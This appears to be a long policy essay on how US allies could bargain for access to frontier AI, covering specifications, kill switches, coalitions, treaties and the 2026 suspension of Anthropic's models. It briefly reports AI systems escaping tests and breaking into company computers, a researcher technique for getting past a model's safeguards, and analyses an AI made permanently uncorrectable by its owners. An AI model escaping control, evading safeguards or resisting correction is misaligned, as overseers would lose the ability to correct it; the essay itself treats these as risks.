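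Patell and Guest's institutional proposals are more ordinary. The US government could publish its procedure for changing a model specification, audit any model whose restrictions had been removed, and allow only a few people to use it. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and consultation before a first strike, an attack designed to prevent retaliation.

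The wording of such laws would matter a lot. A war powers bill from 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Presidents can also delay telling Congress about covert operations, or tell only eight of its leaders.

For an ally, the larger gap is that these measures deal only with attacks. Neither a war powers law nor a peaceful missile would have stopped Trump's tariff threat over Greenland. A specification could in principle forbid AI systems from helping with economic coercion, but governments would struggle to agree on what separates coercion from hard bargaining.

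Limits like these could still give allies time to react. If changing a specification required public notice and a three-month delay, allies could use those months to respond, provided they still had something to withhold. Patell and Guest argue that several weak measures together might reassure an adversary enough to keep it from starting a war. An ally deciding whether to sell chips can act on partial reassurance more easily than that adversary can, because it can ask for more in advance when the limits look weak.

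### A superintelligence that refuses

Davidson wants limits on superintelligence that go much further than a specification officials could change. In his Forethought essay, the AI itself would refuse to help the United States or China crush middle powers, however its owners tried to use it. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but it could not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. He suggests the AI might also ensure that those countries kept equal access to frontier models.

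The argument for expecting the United States to agree is that conquering allies is not one of its important goals. It would give up an option it hardly wants, and in return other countries would cooperate with it economically and have less reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

Davidson raises strong objections to his own proposal. The limit would be binding only if the United States could not escape it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws or bombing the data centres. The AI would therefore have to be permanently more powerful than the American government and armed forces. He calls this an "insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI" and thinks Americans might find it deeply unpopular.

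Verification would be almost as hard. Inspectors would need to know whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower the AI, and they could not learn this just by examining how developers had trained it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks the realistic path is a gradual transfer of control, with no clear point at which people could no longer take it back. Allies might then believe they were protected before they actually were, and Americans might not discover that they had lost control until it was too late.

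Making an AI impossible to change also conflicts with safety, because many researchers think people must be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. If nobody could change the AI, its mistakes would be as permanent as its respect for Canada's borders. Patell and Guest warn that the same technique could lock in malicious principles. For most allies, this seems a worse risk than the one they want to avoid.

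The smaller demands Davidson would make now are more sensible. Allies could ask to see the specifications of powerful AI systems that the US government uses, and press for military AI that obeys international law. Neither demand would require anyone to give up power permanently, and both would help allies notice if American intentions changed.

### Kill switches

Davidson also suggests that allies demand kill switches on American data centres, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project. Under a deal that exchanged chips for access, allies could destroy those data centres if the United States withdrew access after building superintelligence. The threat would remain even after the United States stopped depending on allied chips. He expects such a demand to become realistic only once governments understand the stakes.

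The threat to destroy data centres is out of proportion to most breaches. The Dutch government would be very unlikely to destroy American data centres over a three-week delay in receiving a new model, and Washington would know that. In a serious dispute, the United States would probably treat their destruction as an act of war. If it thought allies were preparing to act, it would have a reason to disable the switches or attack first. A dispute over access could therefore become a military crisis even if neither side wanted one.

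Accidents and deception would be dangerous too. If the chance of someone using a switch by mistake were 2 percent each year, the chance of it happening within twenty years would be about one in three. A hostile country might also try to fake an American breach. Patell and Guest discuss a similar mechanism, in which an American first strike would automatically disable important American assets. They note that the assets could lock temporarily instead of being destroyed, and that a heavier penalty requires everyone to be more certain that nobody can fake the trigger. A temporary lock would be safer than destruction, but it would give a state with a decisive advantage less to fear.

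Washington seems to have little reason to agree to either. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely today to give up so much sovereignty, and they doubt whether it should. A government strong enough to get kill switches could probably also get most of the safer terms in the table.

| Term | What it protects | When it stops working | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Whatever the ally has already received | When the goods age; within about three to five years for chips | Count deliveries; compare them with the newest American systems |
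| Exchange in stages | Continuing access | When the leader no longer needs the next shipment | Measure models, release dates, computing time and price before each shipment |
| Compute for access | Commercial access equal to that of American firms | When the company has little left to lose at the site, or Washington overrides it | Compare what is on sale in both markets; track who owns and finances the site |
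| American chips held abroad | Sovereignty, or whatever else the deal specifies | When the chips become trivial to the leader, or it can take them back | Inspect the chips; watch for the forbidden act |
| Model specifications and hardware limits | Sovereignty against AI-assisted attack | When officials remove the limits or build systems without them | Test known models; track compute to find secret ones |
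| Laws and procedures in the United States | Time and warning before an attack | When officials repeal, evade or ignore them | Follow public notices, audits and reports to Congress |
| Superintelligence that refuses | Sovereignty, and perhaps access | If people or other AI systems can overpower it | No reliable method known |
| Kill switches on data centres | Access, through the threat of destruction | When the leader disables the switches or builds data centres without them | Intrusive inspection; testing carries its own risks |

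## Bargaining alone or as a group

Most of the terms in that table would take more leverage than a single middle power has. Several governments bargaining together might get terms that none could get alone, if they stayed together long enough.

### What a group can add

Countries that offer the same thing have the most to gain from acting together. Suppose an American company would gain $10 billion by building a data centre in Canada, Norway or Australia instead of at home, and it needs only one site. If the three compete, each will undercut the others until the company keeps almost all of the $10 billion. If they agree to accept nothing less than guaranteed access worth $5 billion, the company still does better by accepting those terms than by building at home. The agreement fails if another suitable country, such as Malaysia, stays out and asks for less.

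Suppliers of different products gain in another way, because each can stop the United States from replacing what the others sell. If South Korea withheld memory, Micron would try to build more factories, which would require Dutch lithography machines and Japanese materials. If the Netherlands and Japan withheld those too, South Korea's leverage would last longer. A second embargo might still add little to the immediate harm from the first, since losing either Korean memory or Dutch machines would eventually hurt American chip production.

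A group can also share the cost of retaliation. If American tariffs would cost South Korea $40 billion a year, South Korea might give in quickly on its own, but four governments with a compensation fund could split the loss at $10 billion each. Washington could cancel that saving by putting tariffs on all four, but it would then lose more trade and goodwill.

### How the leader can break a group

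Suppose South Korea and the Netherlands agree to keep supplying the United States only if both get guaranteed access. The invented figures below show the value of the concessions each would receive, with South Korea's first.

| | Netherlands holds out | Netherlands signs alone |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea holds out | 50, 50 | 5, 60 |
| South Korea signs alone | 60, 5 | 20, 20 |

If the Dutch hold out, South Korea gets 50 by holding out too and 60 by signing alone. If the Dutch sign, South Korea gets 5 by holding out and 20 by signing. South Korea does better by signing in both cases, and so do the Dutch, so both sign and get 20 each, though each would have got 50 if both had held out.

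The United States can easily afford to tempt one of them. Satisfying both would cost it 100, while buying off one for 60 and leaving the other with 5 would cost 65. Any offer below 95 to the first defector would save it money. Leicht imagines Washington offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that anyone could count on Britain to refuse.

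The two governments could each put up a deposit that a defector would lose. Against an offer of 60, a deposit of more than 10 would keep South Korea in the group if it trusted the Dutch to stay, and more than 15 would keep it there even if it didn't. But against an offer just under 95, the deposit would have to be about 45, nearly as much as the joint deal is worth. EU members have some protection that the table doesn't include, because they deal with one another on many other matters, where a defector would lose out.

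Members would also face different risks. A South Korean embargo would hurt the United States within months and a Dutch one after a year or more, so Washington would probably retaliate against South Korea first. South Korea, which also relies on American troops, could reasonably ask its partners for compensation or a larger share of the gains. But if it won a rule that guaranteed access for every American ally, Spain would benefit without having withheld anything, so each government would prefer to let another take the risk. A group can reduce this problem by giving access only to members and scaling it to what they contribute.

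### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Middle powers that joined the treaty proposed by Amadori and co-authors would accept limits on their own AI research and a system for verifying compliance. They would also impose comprehensive controls on exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are among the precedents for such trade rules.

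If a country outside the treaty pursued dangerous research, members would raise penalties in steps they had agreed in advance. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and move through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would take each step together, so outsiders would know what to expect and would find it harder to retaliate against any single member. In extreme cases, the treaty would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and let members claim a right of self-defence.

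These obligations would begin only once the signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a government could sign without giving up trade or provoking a superpower.

The GDP threshold is easier to reach than the population threshold. The IMF estimates 2025 world output at about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, so the signatories would need about $23 trillion. The EU has $21 trillion, and adding Britain would be enough. The population threshold is about 1.65 billion people, based on United Nations estimates, and the EU has only 450 million.

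| Possible signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% |
| EU and Britain | 21% | 6% |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% |
| India and Indonesia | 5% | 21% |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% |

The EU and India could therefore bring the treaty into force by themselves. Without India, the six rich signatories in the third row would need at least four more large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India nearly has a veto and is unlikely to join early. ECFR describes India's approach to AI governance as light-touch and finds most middle powers uninterested in regulating AI together.

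Reaching both thresholds wouldn't guarantee much leverage either. Together, the EU and India would control lithography machines but very little of the world's memory or advanced processor production. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, also thinks a coalition could restrain others without worldwide membership, but the coalition it has in mind controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

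In MIRI's plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, somewhat less than some well-known models of 2025 used, and monitor runs above 10^22. Other countries would join because the two strongest states wanted them to. Amadori and co-authors would borrow MIRI's verification rules but have middle powers move first. They hope that as membership grew, each superpower would see that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and that the last one outside would face isolation.

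*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when a superpower would want a moratorium. It finds that a superpower could want one when the harm from losing control of superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy. Sanctions could help by reducing those benefits. But a government confident that it could control superintelligence might accept the sanctions and continue development.

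Critics of the treaty similarly argue that American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses to get it. They also expect Washington to press members one at a time. The treaty's supporters concede that their first version didn't deal with this and suggest very heavy penalties for defectors, but they rely mainly on members being convinced of the danger. If the Dutch government believed that American superintelligence would end Dutch independence or kill the Dutch, a private offer of access would be worth little to it, and the 60 in the payoff table would fall to almost zero. Few governments seem to believe this today.

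The supporters want the treaty in place before AI automates AI research, because a superpower might then think it was close enough to victory to accept any sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates of when this will happen run from 2028 to 2033. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to enter into force after it opened for signature in 1968, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years after it opened in 1993. Both followed years of negotiation. A treaty that opened for signature in 2028 might be in time for the later dates, but it would almost certainly miss the earlier ones.

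### Building a frontier model together

Middle powers could instead pool their resources to build AI of their own. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can split the cost of one model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative projected that a leading training run would cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion. It counted the equivalent of only 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the G7 countries outside the United States in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States.

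Its blueprint proposes a few central laboratories. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff and receive access in proportion. The main precedents are the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The blueprint presents recruitment as promising because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of them have lived in California for years, and the project would have to persuade them to leave.

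ECFR proposes a looser club. The EU would open its planned gigafactories to countries such as Canada and Britain in return for money and access to their public computers. Members would also fund research into alternatives to today's methods, such as AI for robots, in the hope of reaching the frontier more cheaply. Later they would share the results with poorer countries that would otherwise have to choose between American and Chinese systems.

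Leicht thinks a serious attempt to reach the frontier has to copy the one method known to work. He estimates that an allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years. He warns that some of his numbers might be far off but thinks they are of the right order of magnitude.

| Item | $ billion over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
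| Subsidies and payments to contain opposition at home | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and government-owned computers to start with | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |

This is far more than the blueprint projects, because the blueprint covers only a single training run and a single cluster. Leicht also counts failed experiments, coding agents and the political cost of keeping the project going. The staff budget includes about $10 billion to compensate recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving American companies.

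The founders Leicht considers most likely, the EU, Canada and Australia, could afford $125 billion a year, which is half a percent of their combined GDP of about $25 trillion. They would find it harder to get the chips, which come from Nvidia, and the coding agents, the best of which are American. Washington had just restricted Anthropic's models because it feared their abilities, so it would hardly welcome a foreign project to build equivalents.

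Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped chip sales to the project, members would stop supplying lithography machines and materials, along with memory if South Korea had joined. He hopes Nvidia would lobby Washington to allow the sales, because it needs those supplies and likes having many customers. The demand is modest, since the United States would only have to keep selling chips. But making it would use up leverage the same countries could have traded for access to American models.

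He doesn't expect any of this to happen. He told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share of a speculative venture that had no clear customers and was exposed to both American coercion and the country's own voters. He also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. He suggests that the remaining countries commit most of the money and equipment in a way that a defector couldn't reclaim, a version of the deposit described above.

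Others who want middle powers to act quickly also advise against building a frontier model. Davidson says in his Forethought essay that catching up with the United States seems very hard. Leicht and Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Brookings prefers a joint programme for industrial AI, but expects even that to cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. A new EU borrowing programme would also face legal challenges and need unanimous agreement on how to repay the debt.

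The Oxford Martin blueprint says partial success would be worthwhile because members would still have trained staff, good data and useful computers. Leicht thinks a model a few months behind the frontier would be a poor return. Allies can buy the best American models if Washington shares them. If it doesn't, a programme trailing the frontier can't see what to copy, and second-best AI won't protect anyone against the best. He is probably right that $500 billion is too much to spend on trailing the frontier, especially as free open-weight models already offer a fallback. The blueprint's case is stronger for a much smaller programme with limited aims.

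Time is a problem for both plans. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch if things went well, which would use up much of the short window he discussed with Buerkli. A launch in mid-2027 would produce a model in mid-2029 at best. By his estimate, each six months of delay also adds about $100 billion, so the bill would have reached $700 billion.

Europe's record suggests a later date. The blueprint, published in November 2025, assumed there would be five gigafactories by 2027, each with at least 100,000 chips, but the first is now due around mid-2028. Together, the five would have about a sixth of the chips on Leicht's list. ECFR gives no timetable for its club, though sharing existing computers could begin much sooner than building new ones.

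### A common position among chip suppliers

A group could also keep buying American AI and bargain together over the terms. In a reply to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints and demand frontier access before they consider spending $500 billion. They already have the chokepoints, so a failed attempt would cost little money. If the coalition held, it could later take on the $500 billion project.

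The proposal combines Dutch lithography, Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking equipment with energy from Canada and Norway, German industrial data and British expertise. A smaller group of the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might work better, because they control the inputs that are hardest to replace and five governments can agree more easily than ten. Taiwan would be the hardest to recruit, since its survival may depend on American help.

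Such a group would also let the Dutch affect American AI companies without hurting Taiwan and South Korea. The Netherlands could keep supplying factories in both countries while the Taiwanese and South Korean governments withheld chips from American customers, which would affect the United States within months.

guywj concedes that ASML has given Europe almost no leverage so far and that Washington might pick off members of this coalition too. Brookings objects to the whole idea. It warns that using chip supplies as instruments of pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers should want to avoid, and would rather present mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides. Japan, South Korea and the EU also belong to the American-led Pax Silica, which could make a separate bloc look disloyal.

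A defensive agreement might avoid some of these objections. Its members would demand nothing new but would promise to respond together if the United States cut one of them off from models that American firms could still buy. This would be less provocative than an ultimatum and would give the United States no reason to retaliate unless it had acted first. But it would do little to help a country that wants better terms than it has now.

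The chip suppliers could agree on a common position faster than they could conclude a treaty or set up a laboratory, though probably not within months. Even under American pressure, the Dutch took fifteen months to go from Washington's request for export controls in October 2022 to full restrictions. Agreements on arms exports can spread even more slowly. France, Germany and Spain were parties to one signed in September 2021 (UK government, *Agreement on defence export controls*, 2025), but Britain joined only in December 2025 (UK government, *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, 2026). That agreement is a weak guide, because it makes trade easier and nobody thought it urgent. One to two years seems a reasonable guess for the chip suppliers. That fits within a window of a few years, but Taiwan's leverage will already be shrinking by then, and South Korea's may be too.

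### Separate deals

A government that negotiates alone doesn't have to wait for other countries' parliaments. Leicht prefers compute-for-access deals partly because one country and one company can sign them. Britain, acting alone, regained its testing access within weeks. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) also argues that independence has advantages. It describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay and hedge, align with each superpower on selected issues, and mediate between rival sets of rules. Joining a bloc could limit that freedom.

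For many governments, separate deals may be the only feasible option. In the payoff table, two countries that sign separately get 20 each. A government that commits to the group gets 50 if the group holds together and 5 if it breaks up, so it should join only if it thinks the group has better than a one-in-three chance of holding together. A country whose leverage is shrinking should want better odds than that, because it will have less to bargain with if the talks fail after two years.

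Allies that bargain separately can still avoid undercutting one another. They could share draft contracts and refuse any clause that stops them from joining a group later. Each could also ask for a most-favoured-customer clause, under which it automatically gets any better terms that Washington gives another ally. If the United States then offered South Korea 60 to sign alone, it would owe the Dutch 60 as well, so it would have to give up 120 instead of 65 to win over one country. Washington would resist such a clause because a concession to one ally would extend to every other ally that had the clause. Allies could also enforce it only if they knew what Washington had promised the others.

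## Whether allied leverage has already peaked: the record of 2025 and 2026

Allied governments have bargained with Washington over AI since early 2025, and much of the record is public. They have signed technology deals and joined an American supply-chain group. They also gained access to the most powerful American model, then lost it within two weeks. If their leverage has already peaked, the terms they obtain should be getting worse.

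### What would count as evidence

An ally can get a good result without any leverage, because Washington may have wanted the same thing. Judging each episode therefore requires knowing what the ally asked for, what it gave or threatened to withhold, what it got, and whether the United States changed course because of the ally. The last is the hardest to establish, because governments rarely admit that a smaller country made them back down.

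A poor result is just as ambiguous. If South Korea never asks for model access in return for its memory chips and never gets any, the outcome looks the same whether Washington would have refused or agreed at once. An ally's failure is good evidence that its leverage is small only if it made a serious request and backed the request with something valuable.

To show that leverage peaked in 2025, one would also want to compare similar requests from before and after and find that allies got less from the later ones. A single bad month, even one as bad as June 2026, can't show a change over time.

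### The deals of 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the diffusion framework, a set of export rules that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips the lower tiers could buy. India landed in the second tier, and the EU's members fell into different tiers, which threatened any joint European project. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht found it puzzling that the rules drew no meaningful public reaction and little attention from senior officials in the affected governments.

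The United Arab Emirates, which had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, did react by negotiating an export deal that the framework would not have allowed. The Trump administration then scrapped the framework. Leicht called the UAE's negotiation the only serious AI bargaining by a middle power that had become even partly public by then.

By the four tests above, the Emirati deal is the best example of successful leverage in these two years. The Emirates asked for something specific, offered something in return and got what they asked for, and the United States dropped a rule in the process. But Leicht gives a second reason for the change. Parts of the new administration seemed to think the United States would win the AI race by selling as much American technology as possible. If so, the Emirates were asking for something Washington already wanted to sell, and their leverage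 explains only part of the result.

Leicht attributed the silence elsewhere to what he called an awareness gap. In his view, middle-power governments underestimated how far and how fast AI was advancing, so they would not spend diplomatic capital on it. He thought this hurt the United States too, because a government that didn't know how much it would need American AI wouldn't make large, lasting concessions to get it, and might turn to China in desperation once the need became obvious. He added that visits from the heads of AI companies often made European policymakers more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch.

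The technology deals that followed fit his diagnosis fairly well. Britain signed one in September 2025, and Japan and South Korea signed similar ones in October. In June 2026 Leicht still knew of no deal that guaranteed access to models in return for data-centre sites. That is weak evidence of what allies could have got, since they apparently didn't make such a guarantee a condition of signing.

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group launched in December 2025, was a better opportunity. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first signatories, and the EU joined later. Its members include the countries that make the lithography machines, mirrors, memory and chemicals on which American AI depends. They could have asked for guaranteed access to models in return for dependable supplies, but they joined without such a guarantee. When Washington cut off foreigners' access to models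 six months later, it did not exempt members' citizens.

Pax Silica's members missed a chance to ask for something when they joined, but joining did not use up their leverage, and they can ask again. Pax Silica is a political declaration that doesn't oblige South Korea to ship any memory chips. Its members committed to much less than Belgium did when it gave the Americans and British first refusal on its uranium.

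### Fifteen countries get Mythos and lose it

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, it offered the model only to selected partners, so that organisations running critical infrastructure could find and patch flaws in their systems. Around the start of June, it extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

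This access was valuable to those countries because a bank or power company that finds its own security flaws with the best available model can fix them before an attacker finds them. But the access seems to have come from a company's decision about who should patch their systems first, rather than from a bargain. None of the fifteen governments had obtained a promise from Washington to let it continue.

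On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

The US government intervened three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no specific concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter came from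 the Commerce Department.

Britain had done more than most allies to earn an exemption. In the weeks before the launch, its AI Security Institute had helped the US government and private testers look for ways around Fable's safeguards. The order still made no exception for British users, the fifteen countries, or members of Pax Silica. An ally that contributes without attaching conditions may get gratitude, but it has no commitment to invoke when access stops.

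OpenAI had similar trouble with its three GPT-5.6 models. The government required a preview of what the models could do before OpenAI released them widely in July. Winter-Levy calls this a ban on public release in one place and apparent strong-arming in another, so it is unclear how formal the restriction was. Because it applied to the American public as well as to foreigners, it is weaker evidence of how Washington treats allies. It does show that the June order was not simply the result of a quarrel with Anthropic.

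Access to Anthropic's models returned in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let the company give Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on how to extend access to more of its American and international partners.

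### Why Washington lifted the controls

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company also says that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extremely strong.

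By Anthropic's account, however, the technical fix removed very little danger. The company found that every other model it tested, including older ones of its own, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in calling the flaw minor. But if it is right, an attacker locked out of Fable could have used another model, and the classifier mattered mainly because it gave the administration a reason to reverse itself.

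The administration also got promises from Anthropic, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter that Reuters saw, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. The company said it would give officials early access to its most advanced models, lend them technical staff and set aside computing capacity for their research.

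Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to agree. It was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's products at will. Politico reported that, before the order, Anthropic had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Pressure from American users probably helped too. Since Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, an order aimed at foreigners also cut off American companies that were using the product. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly objected to the government "picking the customers". His company had its own release at stake, so the administration faced complaints from the two leading American developers at once.

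Neither Lutnick's letter nor Anthropic's account mentions pressure from any allied government. This is weak evidence that there was none, because neither Lutnick nor Anthropic had much reason to mention it. The order in which users regained access to Mythos is stronger evidence. American organisations came first and foreign ones had to wait, but if allies had forced the change, one would expect allied governments to be among the first.

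A rough calculation shows how much each clue matters. Suppose the probability that allied pressure played a substantial part starts at 50 percent. Suppose also that public accounts would leave it out 70 percent of the time if it had played such a part, and 95 percent of the time if it had not. This omission then lowers the probability only to 42 percent. Now suppose that Washington would have served American organisations first 30 percent of the time if allies were pressing effectively, and 80 percent of the time if they were not. The probability then falls to about 22 percent. These inputs are guesses, but with any reasonable choice of them, allied pressure would remain a possible minor cause.

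The episode is also weak evidence about the allies' hardware leverage. The controls lasted 18 days, and even a Korean memory embargo would need months to hurt American AI companies. The allies could have helped to end the cut-off only by threatening later action, and no such threat is on the public record. The allies' lack of a fast response in June 2026 is therefore not evidence that the United States could do without their chips.

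Wired's report about SK Telecom offers a competing explanation for the order. If the South Korean company's alleged Chinese ties were part of the reason, then an ally's access helped cause the cut-off, and the new classifier did not address the worry about those ties. That would also explain why foreign organisations were the last to regain access to Mythos.

Bove describes the outcome as a return to the position before the order. That is roughly true for most users, although *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that some found the restored model more restrictive with coding and basic biology. Allied governments were worse off than in May, because American officials would now see new models early and help decide how Anthropic released them, while no allied government had gained a similar role.

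Allies may also have less protection next time. In June, Anthropic could not check nationality, so the order hurt Americans too, and this helped the allies. A company that fears another such order has good reason to build a system for checking. With that system in place, Washington could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, and far fewer people with influence there would complain.

### What allies asked for afterwards

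Leicht seems to have been wrong to predict that middle powers would get no wake-up call because things would get worse only gradually. Governments paid far more attention to AI after June, though the cut-off was only one cause. That summer, AI systems also escaped from tests and broke into real companies' computers, and leading executives began to warn that development was moving too fast.

Allies mostly reacted to those incidents. On 21 September, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint appeal, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.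 It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The official list at the launch has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo both signed for Finland and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore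 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* also starts from 21 and adds nine countries that signed soon afterwards. It is safest to say that 20 countries and the Commission signed at the launch and that about 30 countries had signed by late October.

Which countries were on the first list matters more than how many. Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and the United Arab Emirates were on it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the United States, China, Britain and France were not. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were also missing, and they control the supplies whose loss would hurt American AI companies soonest.

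The appeal is better evidence of what these governments care about than of how much power they have. It offers nothing in return for what it asks and threatens no consequences for refusal. It is not binding, creates no institution and names no thresholds. It mentions access only in general terms, saying that stronger oversight should not make the benefits of AI more unequal between countries. Its main aim is to restrain dangerous development, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed attempt to win access.

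Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the signatories were neglecting the power they already had. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU to enforce its existing laws against leading developers, with penalties in the billions and prison for executives. The EU could impose fines without American consent, and doing so would be an unusually direct test of European leverage because Washington would have to decide how hard to defend its companies.

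The initiative's next step was an online meeting in October. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that leaders from 31 countries took part, a count of attendees rather than signatories. Experts from interested countries are to study how to make the use of AI safer and which international mechanisms might help. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot programme for reporting AI incidents and near misses, modelled on the way airlines learn from theirs. A government can start such a programme without waiting for the United States, though reports from American laboratories would be the most useful.

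Meanwhile, the United States and China opened their own dialogue on AI. Middle powers would benefit if it made war or a serious accident less likely. But they are not part of it, and the two leaders could agree on rules for who gets which models without consulting anyone else. The dialogue suggests that Washington believes it needs China's agreement on the biggest risks but can inform its allies later.

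France took a different approach by involving AI companies. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron's office announced the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain as supporters. It also counts ten participating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and be ready to shut systems down when something goes badly wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

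Six governments got two of the most important American developers to sign commitments that Washington had not endorsed, which is more than the September appeal achieved. But the call has no timetable or penalties, and it promises testing, not dependable access. The companies also had their own reasons to sign, since they had been asking for common standards. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the discussion and favoured technical cooperation on assessing risks, but said countries might take different approaches to monitoring models.

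Britain stayed off the September list, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham used his speech to the UN General Assembly to promise British leadership on a global agreement. Burnham also wants AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, went to London and called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI.

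On 12 November Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Cabinet Office published. They will explore shared computing infrastructure for public work, joint testing of military AI, and closer ties between their AI security bodies. They also hope to find commercial uses for new AI chips from either country. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and the work depends on what money each side has available. If the work succeeds, though, Norwegian electricity and British expertise could give both countries more computing power of their own to fall back on in the next cut-off, which the larger declarations would not do.

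### Three readings

The table shows what the allies offered or threatened in each of the main episodes, what they got, and whether their actions led Washington to change course. The last column is a judgement, since nobody outside the American government knows for certain why it acted.

| Episode | What the allies offered or threatened | What they got | Did Washington change course because of them? |
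|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati chip deal, 2025 | Money and energy | Advanced chips, and the end of a rule that stood in the way | Probably in part |
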